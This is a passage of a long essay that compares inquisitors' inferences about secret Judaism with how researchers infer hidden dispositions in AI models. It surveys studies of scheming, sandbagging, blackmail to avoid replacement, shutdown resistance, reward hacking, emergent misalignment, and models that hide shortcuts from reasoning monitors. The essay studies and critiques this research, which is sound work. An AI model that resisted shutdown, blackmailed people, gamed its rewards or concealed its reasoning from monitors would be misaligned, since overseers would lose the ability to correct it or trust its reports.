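That would be a mistake, because the figure leaves out every innocent person whom the court convicted and includes some people who were probably guilty. Suspending a case did not clear the defendant, and even an acquittal did not always mean that the defendant had no secret beliefs. Pero Rodríguez de Villanueva was the son of Elvira Sánchez, who was said to have kissed the scroll. Juana de la Serna said that his parents would eat only meat that he or his brother had slaughtered. A Jewish acquaintance testified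 that Pero had once sworn by the God "in whom you believe and I believe". The tribunal condemned both his parents in 1492 and burned their remains, but in 1499, long after Pero's death, it absolved him. The judges may have had good reasons for treating him differently, but nobody could safely use him as a known example of a sincere Catholic.

The figure also could not serve as a false-positive rate, which is a share of all the people without the hidden belief, most of whom had no contact with a court. In *EMID*, an article about the database, Knutsen estimates that perhaps only one denunciation in twenty led to a formal trial. The database omits the other nineteen unless they later became part of a trial, and it omits families who changed their linen on Saturday but were never reported. A historian would need to know how many such families there were to calculate the rate for clean linen.

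The totals also cover every offence, including bigamy and blasphemy. The researchers recorded charges in broad categories because even the inquisitors needed theologians to tell some offences apart. As a result, the database does not show which defendants were accused of avoiding pork or fasting. Except for Toledo, it does not yet systematically record who confessed or who was tortured. Most of the governing council's papers from before 1561 are lost, and the early tribunals focused more heavily on conversos than later ones did.

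Those early courts could be much more severe than the averages over three centuries. Salomon reports that 376 trials survive from the Cuenca tribunal's first years, 1489 to 1500, and that all but six concerned Judaizing. The trials led to 127 executions, two of them in effigy, or about one for every three trials. In the national count cited earlier, the Inquisition burned fewer than 2 percent of defendants in person.

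Portuguese figures don't show how many of the accused were innocent either. Marcocci and Paiva (2013), in *História da Inquisição Portuguesa*, put the total at more than 45,300 trials, including about 13,650 at Goa in India. *Inquisitorial Punishments in Lisbon and Évora*, an analysis of more than 8,000 people sentenced between 1636 and 1778, found that about 6 percent were executed and that New Christians were more likely than Old Christians to die or go to prison. That difference might reflect prejudice or the charges each group usually faced.

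### Fifteen converts from Lleida

Reading a few trials closely can sometimes show more than counting thousands. In *Claves e identidades de los judeoconversos de Lleida según los procesos inquisitoriales*, Motis Dolader (2014) studied fifteen converts from Lleida, in Catalonia, whom inquisitors tried in the early 1490s. Two thirds were women, and most came from families of modest craftsmen.

Fourteen of the fifteen were accused of keeping the Yom Kippur fast, the Jewish day of atonement, and eight of keeping the Sabbath. Only three were accused of anything to do with meat. Keeping the fast is better evidence of secret Judaism than disliking bacon, because a person has to know the date and go without food for a day. These converts could also learn from Jews in Lleida, which had a Jewish community until July 1492. Aldonça Sisona, a tailor's widow, said her mother and a Jewish woman had led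 her into the practices. Francina Ginovesa had given oil to the synagogue.

Motis Dolader finds that the practices were generally cultural, helping people to socialise and express who they were. Judaism does not separate custom from worship as neatly as the inquisitors' questions required, and he thinks the inquisitors merged custom with belief when it suited them. Yet he also finds that many of the fifteen were sceptical of Christian doctrine and secretly believed the Law of Moses was the true way to salvation. Both explanations could be true of the same person. A woman might begin to fast because her mother asked her to, continue because her friends did, and also believe that fasting would save her soul.

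He found that these converts had not picked up the practices at home as children, although their parents often urged them to take part later. This complicates the argument from upbringing. Vicente Pradell, a shoemaker, named a converso, his wife and his mother-in-law. Pere Manuel Salvat, who made sieves, named his wife. People like them may have taken part to keep the peace with a wife or mother-in-law, which would be an innocent explanation, but childhood habit does not explain what they did.

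The evidence for their beliefs comes largely from confessions and formal oaths made to a court with power over them, so it has the weakness already described. All fifteen had also come before the Inquisition because somebody suspected them. Their cases show that custom and belief existed side by side in one town, but not what share of its conversos held the belief.

### What range the evidence permits

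Some accusations were right and others were wrong. People such as Cardoso practised Judaism openly once they could, and others declared their belief at the stake, but the court itself sometimes found that the testimony was false. The records do not support a single figure for the share of wrong accusations, or a false-positive rate for any custom treated as a sign of secret Judaism.

The following table shows what share of accusations would be wrong if an inquisitor in the invented town accused every converso household that avoided pork. The hit rate is again 90 percent.

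| Share of converso households that are secretly observant | 10% of the others avoid pork | 30% of the others avoid pork | 60% of the others avoid pork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 86% wrong |
| 30% | 21% wrong | 44% wrong | 61% wrong |
| 60% | 7% wrong | 18% wrong | 31% wrong |

None of these combinations is absurd for a Castilian town in the 1480s. Historians who think that most conversos were secret Jews would choose a row near the bottom, while Netanyahu would want one above the top row. Choosing a column is even harder, because historians have at least argued about the base rate, but nobody has figures for how many sincere Catholics from converso families avoided pork.

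Real tribunals did not accuse everyone who showed a sign. They dropped most denunciations, which probably removed some of the weakest cases and so lowered the share of innocent people on trial. They also pressed the people they arrested to name others. This brought in relatives and friends who might have shown no sign, which could have raised the share. No surviving record shows which practice had the larger effect.

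## AI behaviour in tests as evidence of hidden dispositions

In a test published in November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra appeared to cheat at chess in all twenty games. Its instructions said the test measured "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine that was available on the computer, won nineteen games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) then added a definition of "your own ability" that limited it to the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra played five more games without the engine and lost.

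The first twenty games look like evidence of a disposition to cheat, but Hoang suggests a simpler cause. A model trained to use tools may treat them as part of its ability. Five games is a small sample, but a model that still used the engine half the time would have only about a 3 percent chance of avoiding it in all five. Astra's silence about the engine is harder to interpret, because a cheat would keep quiet about it, but a player who thought engines were allowed might not mention it either.

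People who test AI can separate a disposition from other causes of the same behaviour by running the same model thousands of times and changing one detail at a time, though they have not always done so. No inquisitor could do what Hoang did. The court at Ciudad Real could not change one circumstance in Juan González Pintado's kitchen and see whether he still had his meat washed.

### What evaluators look at

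The most striking evidence comes from staged scenarios, in which testers give a model a role, some software and an opportunity to do harm, and record what it does. Apollo Research, a British non-profit that examines models for their developers, lists the results of many such tests in *Scheming research*. Among other things, it looks for sabotage and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In February 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than people at the tasks it used to measure the ability to sabotage AI research. In March it reported that GPT-5.4 rarely engaged in sabotage or covert deception, at rates similar to those of GPT-5.3-Codex. These findings are consistent because the first concerns *capability*, or what a model can do, and the second concerns *propensity*, or what it tends to do.

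Questionnaires are easier to run, but Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' answers to them were a poor guide to the advice the models gave. On dilemmas that divided human raters almost evenly, a single model gave the same advice more than 90 percent of the time on average. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, at least 83 percent of the answers still favoured the same action on average. Models trained on similar text may agree for that reason alone, much as the de Mora relatives' confessions may have matched because they faced the same judges. A tester who counts the ten answers as ten confirmations of one finding could therefore be misled.

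A model's comments about its own conduct have a similar weakness. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that a model may write "I may be wrong" without being more careful about what it asserts. Text written by careful people contains many such phrases, so a model can learn the wording without learning to be careful.

Many current models also write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns against treating this text as a view of the hidden process, though it seems to be the closest thing to one. Researchers have tested it by adding a hint about the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint often changed the model's answer, but the written reasoning mentioned it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases, according to *Lessons from a Chimp*, a review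 of the field by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025). Some researchers interpret the omission as concealment. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often a model with nothing to conceal would leave the hint out.

| Sign | What a tester may infer from it | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action in a staged scenario | The model would do the same in real use | Ambiguous instructions, role-play, a mistake, excessive persistence with a task, test awareness |
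| Answers to a questionnaire | Stable values or traits | The wording of the question, imitation of how people answer |
| Description of its own conduct | An accurate account of its tendencies | Phrases learned from training text, training that rewards sounding careful |
| Written reasoning | The process that led to the action | Text that leaves out real causes, role-play, training that penalised certain words |

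### Apes that seemed to talk

Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reviewed research on *scheming*, or pursuing unwanted goals covertly and strategically. They thought the research resembled attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. She signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase for a new animal. She might instead have been naming the water and the bird separately, since both were in front of her. The trainers had raised her like a child, and they recorded what impressed them without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

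Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild ones. He recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used sixteen signs to ask repeatedly for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace concluded that the apes might just have learned to keep signing until they got a treat. After he published this in 1979, funding for the research collapsed.

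Summerfield and colleagues found similar habits in research on AI scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out software. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which could not use the web.

The reviewers also objected to missing or weak control conditions. In one sandbagging experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. This shows that models can follow such an instruction, but it gives no reason to expect a model to sandbag without being told to. In a chess experiment, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, which the reviewers accepted as real cheating. But the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as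 hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a weak player makes unexpected moves too.

They argued that some of the alarm comes from the story surrounding a test. If testers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, any wavering between the two looks like resistance to shutdown. If testers instead told it to recommend one dessert and then gave it evidence that another was better, it might waver in much the same way, but nobody would worry.

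Finally, they thought researchers were too quick to use words such as "pretending" for systems that can take on many roles. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly, even in improvised scenes, has not shown us what he would do off stage. The comparison is limited, because a model that plays an office assistant in a test may also play one in a real office, with a real email account.

### How the researchers replied

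Critics of AI safety research welcomed the paper. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the paper showed a method designed to grab headlines. The researchers who wrote it did not go that far. They said they wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously, and that their criticisms did not apply to every study.

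Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told Transformer that he felt critics were grouping his work with weaker studies. But Summerfield and colleagues had praised his experiment for comparing two closely matched conditions. Sören Mindermann, who worked on a study that they criticised, agreed that machine-learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but he thought the field would still need quick exploratory work because models change so fast. The reviewers had conceded much of this. Unlike chimpanzees, AI models become more capable every few months, so a test with every possible control might describe a model that nobody uses any more.

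The sharpest disagreement was over a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to stop him from replacing them. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, said his team closed off the models' other options until the harmful one looked best. If a model emailed the chief executive for help, for example, the team added a line saying that the executive was on a plane. Lynch said they wanted to make the danger vivid, and that a model could always have accepted its replacement.

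He is right that nobody ordered the models to use blackmail, and the experiment shows developers that a model will do so in some circumstances. It is much less useful for distinguishing models with a dangerous disposition from those without one, because testers who keep revising a scenario until the harmful act appears may get it from both. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1. José Orallo, who studies evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right questions are how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and what mechanism produces it.

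### A model that would not shut down

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told an audience in London about a chatbot that had acted to avoid being replaced. He took this to mean that it really did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the transcripts and found that a person had told the chatbot to care about the goal it then protected.

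In 2025, Google DeepMind checked a similar claim more carefully. Palisade Research had given models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown. DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a close copy of this experiment. The researchers read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and then changed the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times.

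| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7 percent figure makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. In many of the other runs, the model did nothing worse than try to hand in the answers early. When it did not comply in the second version, it always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in its reasoning. The new instructions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

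The researchers concluded that the model persisted with a task because it could not tell which of two orders took priority. If it had a strong drive to survive, it should have shown some resistance when threatened with replacement, but it showed none.

In Palisade's own follow-up, however, clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and the DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later and much larger study, covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions,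 than in the user's message. A simple wish to survive would not obviously produce that pattern.

A commenter on the DeepMind post thought the team had overlooked the main concern, which was that a capable model may resist shutdown without valuing its own survival, because staying switched on helps it complete almost any task. The commenter expected more training on long tasks to strengthen this reasoning, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the experiment was consistent with a narrow version of this argument, in which a model protects the particular task it has been given, but was no longer evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself.

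Both could be right. The results are strong evidence against a survival drive that overrides clear orders in this setting, but they cannot rule out a weaker tendency that clear orders suppress. A model that resists interruption out of persistence is still hard to interrupt when its orders are unclear, as they often are.

Later work has not settled how much this explanation covers. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal, and that businesses hardly ever use such language. But Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that her team's prompts had not used it either, and the models in her experiments still acted to stop other models from being shut down. Her team considered the explanation that the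 models were reproducing a pattern from human writing, where people protect those they care about, according to a second Fortune article (2026). Behaviour outside the laboratory can be just as hard to explain. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. It said that this might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

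### Twelve circumstances, varied separately

The most systematic attempt to separate these causes also came from the AI Security Institute. Summerfield and colleagues had singled out an earlier study, co-written by Olli Järviniemi, for calling a model's omission "spontaneous deception" when the model might not have classed the omitted request as unethical. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) acted on much of their critique. They registered their analysis in advance, tested 23 models and collected 628,653 samples.

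Researchers built eleven environments, some variations on one scenario, in which a model could do something its users would not want. In one, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can hide a security alert about an AI system. The researchers called such acts "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values are to blame, which the experiment could not show.

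The team varied twelve circumstances independently within each environment, except in a few cases where one did not fit. Six of these, which the team called strategic, ought to matter to a system calculating how to reach a goal. The other six had no obvious bearing on that calculation.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions against acting in ways people would disapprove of |
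| Whether its values conflict with people's | Instructions to act alone or to consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the act would achieve its purpose | Date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether its reasoning is supposedly private | Label placed around its reasoning |

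To measure the effect of each factor, they used Bayesian logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each circumstance raises or lowers the odds of an event, along with the uncertainty. In their model,

odds of an unsanctioned act = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

where *b* sets the starting level for a given model and environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor. Adding a contribution inside the brackets multiplies the odds. A factor that doubles the odds moves a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, or a rate of 33 percent to 50 percent. The method treats these as equal effects, although one is a rise of a single percentage point and the other a rise of seventeen.

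The team then compared how well the regression fitted the data with only the strategic factors, with only the non-strategic ones, and with all twelve. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the improvements over a regression with no factors at all, then:

strategic share = (*A* − *B* + *C*) ÷ 2*C*

Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the other factors alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The two groups overlap by 10 units, which the formula splits equally, so the strategic factors account for 55 of the 100 units, or 55 percent.

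The result was close to that. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the regression explained, and for most models the share was between 30 and 70 percent. The team could calculate a share for only 17 of the 23 models, because the data for the other six were inconclusive. They found no clear trend towards more or less strategic behaviour in more capable models.

That result counts against two simple explanations. Threats and conflicts of values explained more than they should have if unsanctioned acts were only a response to odd wording. Whether the act would work had only a small effect, but it should have mattered a good deal if the models were calculating how to reach a goal. Järviniemi and colleagues take this small effect as some evidence that a model responds more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of its act. They add that they had often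 made the act's chance of working less conspicuous than the threats and conflicts, which sometimes ran to several paragraphs.

The team admits that the boundary between the two groups of factors is also uncertain. Stating a goal in the instructions was among the strongest influences and counts as strategic. But a model that pursues a goal because its instructions contain one is also following them, so some of the "strategic" half may be obedience.

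Some of the unsanctioned acts may not have been bad. In one environment, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models almost always sent it when there was no conflict of values but often did not when there was one, and the regression showed a very large effect. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user to clarify the request. Many employers would consider this prudent, even though it is a failure to follow an instruction.

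### The danger of circular analysis

The models usually did nothing wrong in the first versions of these environments. Like Lynch, the team had to revise the scenarios until some unsanctioned acts appeared, which creates a problem they call *circular analysis*.

Suppose a tester writes a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and the model behaves well. The tester rewrites the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat of replacement as a control, and the misbehaviour becomes less common. This drop doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehaviour, because the tester kept that version of the scenario for its high rate of misbehaviour, and some of that rate was luck. Almost any later change, even to the name of the company in the scenario, would probably have lowered it.

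Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by never tuning a scenario to a single arrangement. They tested each revision on random combinations of the twelve factors and kept changes that raised the average rate of misconduct across those combinations. They also chose the models for these trials at random, so that the scenarios would not suit one model's weaknesses. A scenario developed this way has no built-in tendency to produce more misconduct when a threat is present, so comparing results with and without the threat is much fairer.

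The safeguard protects comparisons between conditions but not the overall rate, because every environment came from a search for misconduct. The team says it is unclear how well the findings carry over to ordinary use.

### When a model may recognise the test

A model may suspect that it is being tested, and changing one detail of the test at a time may not remove this confound. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini reasoned about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it did not comply at once. It did so in 89 percent of the failures that followed an advance warning, though there were fewer of these. A model that treats a shutdown notice as an obstacle in a game may try to get round it, and a tester would then record resistance that might not occur with a real notice.

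Testers can also make the opposite error, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as a secret Jew in Castile might make a point of eating bacon in front of the cook. Good conduct is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test, but bad conduct may be too, so testers have no simple way to correct for test awareness.

It is difficult to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In one method, researchers show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Models do much better than chance, but Summerfield and colleagues object that classifying somebody else's conversation is different from recognising one's own situation. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors.

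Järviniemi and colleagues looked instead for cases where a model, unprompted, raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning. Among the models whose reasoning they could consistently read, Anthropic's most recent ones, the Claude 4.5 family, did this most often. The team expected obvious threats and conflicts to make models suspect a test, but these at most roughly doubled the odds that a model would mention one. Whether people would review the model's actions had about as large an effect. The team could not explain the pattern well, and they warn that test awareness may limit how far their other findings apply. They also could not detect a model that recognised the test but did not write it down.

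They also checked a rumour among researchers that a particular label for the reasoning section had become a cue because so many published safety tests had used it. The most capable models did behave slightly differently when they saw the label.

### What happens when training acts on the sign

Developers often train models by trial and error, rewarding good results and penalising bad ones. A model may then find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well, and so penalised a sign of misconduct.

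During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model, and features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common over the same period.

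The sign is an open mention of a shortcut, and the hidden fact is that the model took one. At the start of training, the model mentioned 88.8 percent of the shortcuts it took, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have missed about one in nine. By the end, the model mentioned only 63.6 percent, and the monitor would have missed more than one in three. The monitor's miss rate more than tripled, although the wording of its test had not changed.

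Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the silence, rather than longer training in general. Both figures come from small runs, though, and may not hold for larger ones.

The edicts of faith had a similar effect on conversos, who could hear which customs would get them denounced and keep those customs out of sight. Conversos had to understand the danger and decide to hide, but training can produce concealment whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intention to conceal. If training penalises shortcuts that the model mentions in its written reasoning and rewards those it leaves out, the unmentioned ones will become more common. Testers who want written reasoning to remain a useful sign therefore have reason not to penalise unwelcome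 content in it.

### Why behaviour still counts

An inherited custom harmed nobody, so a court had no excuse for misreading it, but much of the conduct in AI tests would do harm whatever caused it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures. If a model falsifies a company's accounts, the company can take it off the job without first knowing whether it was scheming, playing a part or misreading its orders.

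The company needs to know what caused the behaviour to decide what to do next. If unclear orders caused it, clearer orders may be enough, as they were for Gemini in the shutdown experiment. If the model would do the same under clear orders, the company needs a different model or much closer supervision. The cause also determines how far the result applies to untested situations.

Seeing the same behaviour in varied settings can help narrow down its causes. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, stating a goal or adding a conflict of values did not always have a large effect on a particular model in a particular environment, but when it did, unsanctioned acts became more common in 92 percent of cases. A quirk of one scenario could not easily produce that consistency. The effects of other influences vary much more. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found that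 phrases urging Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to think long-term and act independently had opposite effects in two prompts, so a test using only one of them would have shown a tendency that the other reversed.

The most informative variations in a test are those that should make no difference if an innocent explanation is true. *Why do models task game?*, an analysis from August 2026, examined models that appeared to seek credit for a task without doing it as the user intended. Two innocent explanations were that the models were applying a crude rule of thumb, or that they were trying to do what the user wanted and getting it wrong. The analysis found that one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, behaved differently depending on whether the evidence it saw suggested oversight, a capable grader or credit for partial success. If the model had honestly misunderstood the task, its behaviour should not depend on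 how good the grader is.

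## Training experiments in which the same behaviour has different meanings

Researchers can also vary how a model acquired a habit. They can train two copies of one model to write the same faulty code, give only one copy an innocent reason for it, and compare how the two behave in conversations unrelated to code. Nobody could make this comparison for a converso's daughter, because nobody could observe how she would have behaved if she had learned the same customs for a different reason.

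### Faulty code with and without a good reason

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They used *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and got code with a security hole and no warning about it. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but in unrelated conversations they also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned this way, gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time when testers made the questions look like coding tasks.

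The original experiment also included models trained on the same insecure answers, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a course on security. I will call this the classroom data. Models trained to write secure code did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Neither did the models trained on the classroom data, so the insecure code alone could not explain the wider misconduct.

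Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, examined how the two sets of examples would change an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, and an example's *gradient* gives the direction in which training on it would adjust them. Gradients tended to point in similar directions within each set but were often unrelated or opposed across the two sets. The opposition may partly come from the method, because Giordani subtracted an average before comparing the gradients, and two groups that differ at all tend to fall on opposite sides of their shared average. Still, the result suggests that training on the same answer can change a model differently depending on the request.

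Giordani doubts that the training created a new disposition. The fine-tuned model assigned a sample harmful reply about the same probability as the original model had before its developers trained it to follow instructions safely. Training on insecure code might therefore weaken the safety training and expose older tendencies. Which explanation is right would matter to a developer looking for a remedy, but either way, insecure code is more worrying in a model that learned to write it without a legitimate reason.

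### One added sentence

The requests need not differ much. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example during training and removed it for the tests. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code even without the sentence. A tester who looked only at their code would have seen the same behaviour as in the misaligned models.

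The meaning of the added text mattered. Text that described subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a similar passage that mentioned code without errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that if an instruction already makes the bad answer likely, training has less to change in the model's general behaviour. They think the classroom requests worked the same way.

Training models on examples that expressed unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced emergent misalignment. Training them on popular tastes did not. This does not support the inquisitors' belief that odd customs reveal hidden wrongdoing, because the training on odd tastes caused the misconduct, whereas an inquisitor who saw a woman refuse bacon was trying to find out what she already believed.

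The effect can also depend on features of the examples that nobody meant to test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely due to differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

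### The comparison group was not entirely clean

Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment in the classroom models too. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the classroom data and asked each copy eight questions, 100 times each. Ordinary versions of the questions produced almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers put each question inside a message about preparing class materials, which said that the answer would contain no intentional errors, the rate rose to 7.1 percent. The rate stayed near zero with either wording for copies trained on secure code, so the message alone did not cause the misaligned answers.

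The same classroom training and message produced a rate of only 0.3 percent in GPT-4o. Including a legitimate reason in the training examples seems to have removed nearly all the wider misconduct from GPT-4o, but some remained in GPT-4.1 and appeared only in conversations that resembled the training.

Adding ordinary good examples to the training data could hide the misconduct in a similar way. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, 25 percent were. A tester who did not know about the insecure code would have had little reason to try that format.

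An added sentence like the one Tan and colleagues used can become a cue for the trained behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples, under the instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. Some often did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction but shares most of its words.

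### Cheating with and without permission

The models in the insecure-code experiments copied examples they were given. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, described earlier, which models can learn through trial and error. They told models about ways to cheat, either in the instructions or through invented documents, and trained them on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The tasks came from Anthropic's training of its Claude models.

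The models learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. According to Dubiński and colleagues, when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

Outsiders could not repeat this exactly without Anthropic's models and tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built a public version using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that the expected answers were wrong. A model could pass by making its program exit before the tests ran, or by writing the wrong answers into the program. The researchers ran the training five times under each condition.

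The researchers then tested the models for other misconduct. In one test, the model worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored worse on the misconduct tests than models trained on a repaired version of the tasks. Models trained with the instruction that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

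Suppose a customer catches one of these models cheating and wants to know whether it would frame a colleague. If the only other models are those trained on the repaired tasks, cheating is a useful warning, because those models don't cheat. But if the model may have been trained with permission to cheat, its cheating is weak evidence. Models that learned to cheat do so whether or not they had permission in training, so cheating has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for telling the two groups apart. A customer who overlooks the models trained with permission is therefore using the wrong reference group.

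MacDiarmid and colleagues think permission works by breaking the association between cheating and other bad conduct that models learn from human writing. On that view, rewarding a forbidden shortcut also strengthens the tendency towards other bad conduct, while rewarding a permitted one mostly strengthens a habit of taking shortcuts when the instructions allow them.

### Approval that did not help

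Jose and Stastny tried giving the permission earlier, before the model learned to cheat. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model's responses were favourable to reward hacking, even when another speaker argued against it, and more approving of its own cheating than the original model's were.

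Training on the documents made the later misconduct worse. After learning to cheat, the models that had trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those that had not. The documents had already raised misconduct on one test before the models learned to cheat, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out.

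A tester who asked the model about cheating would have found its answers reassuring, but those answers did not predict what the model would learn from being rewarded for cheating. The experiment used one model and far less text than a company might use to shape a model's values, so a larger effort might succeed. Still, it shows why a developer can't assume that changing what a model says about a habit also changes which other behaviours come with it.

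### When cheating does not spread

Cheating without permission does not always lead to wider misconduct either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports an attempt at the AI Security Institute to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models. All four learned to cheat when the instructions described the methods, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. One version of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, framed the colleague in 27 percent of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 3 percent of direct questions about its aims.

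They did not find a clear benefit from permission. But they tested it on a smaller Olmo model, with only one training run for each of six instructions, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are better evidence on this point, though they also come from a single model.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports a weak result. GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored zero on the main test for misalignment, as did a comparison model that had not learned to hack. However, the researchers found an increase in internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona", which they took as a possible early warning. A developer who finds a model cheating therefore has reason to look for other misconduct, but not to assume it.

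### A preference hidden in numbers

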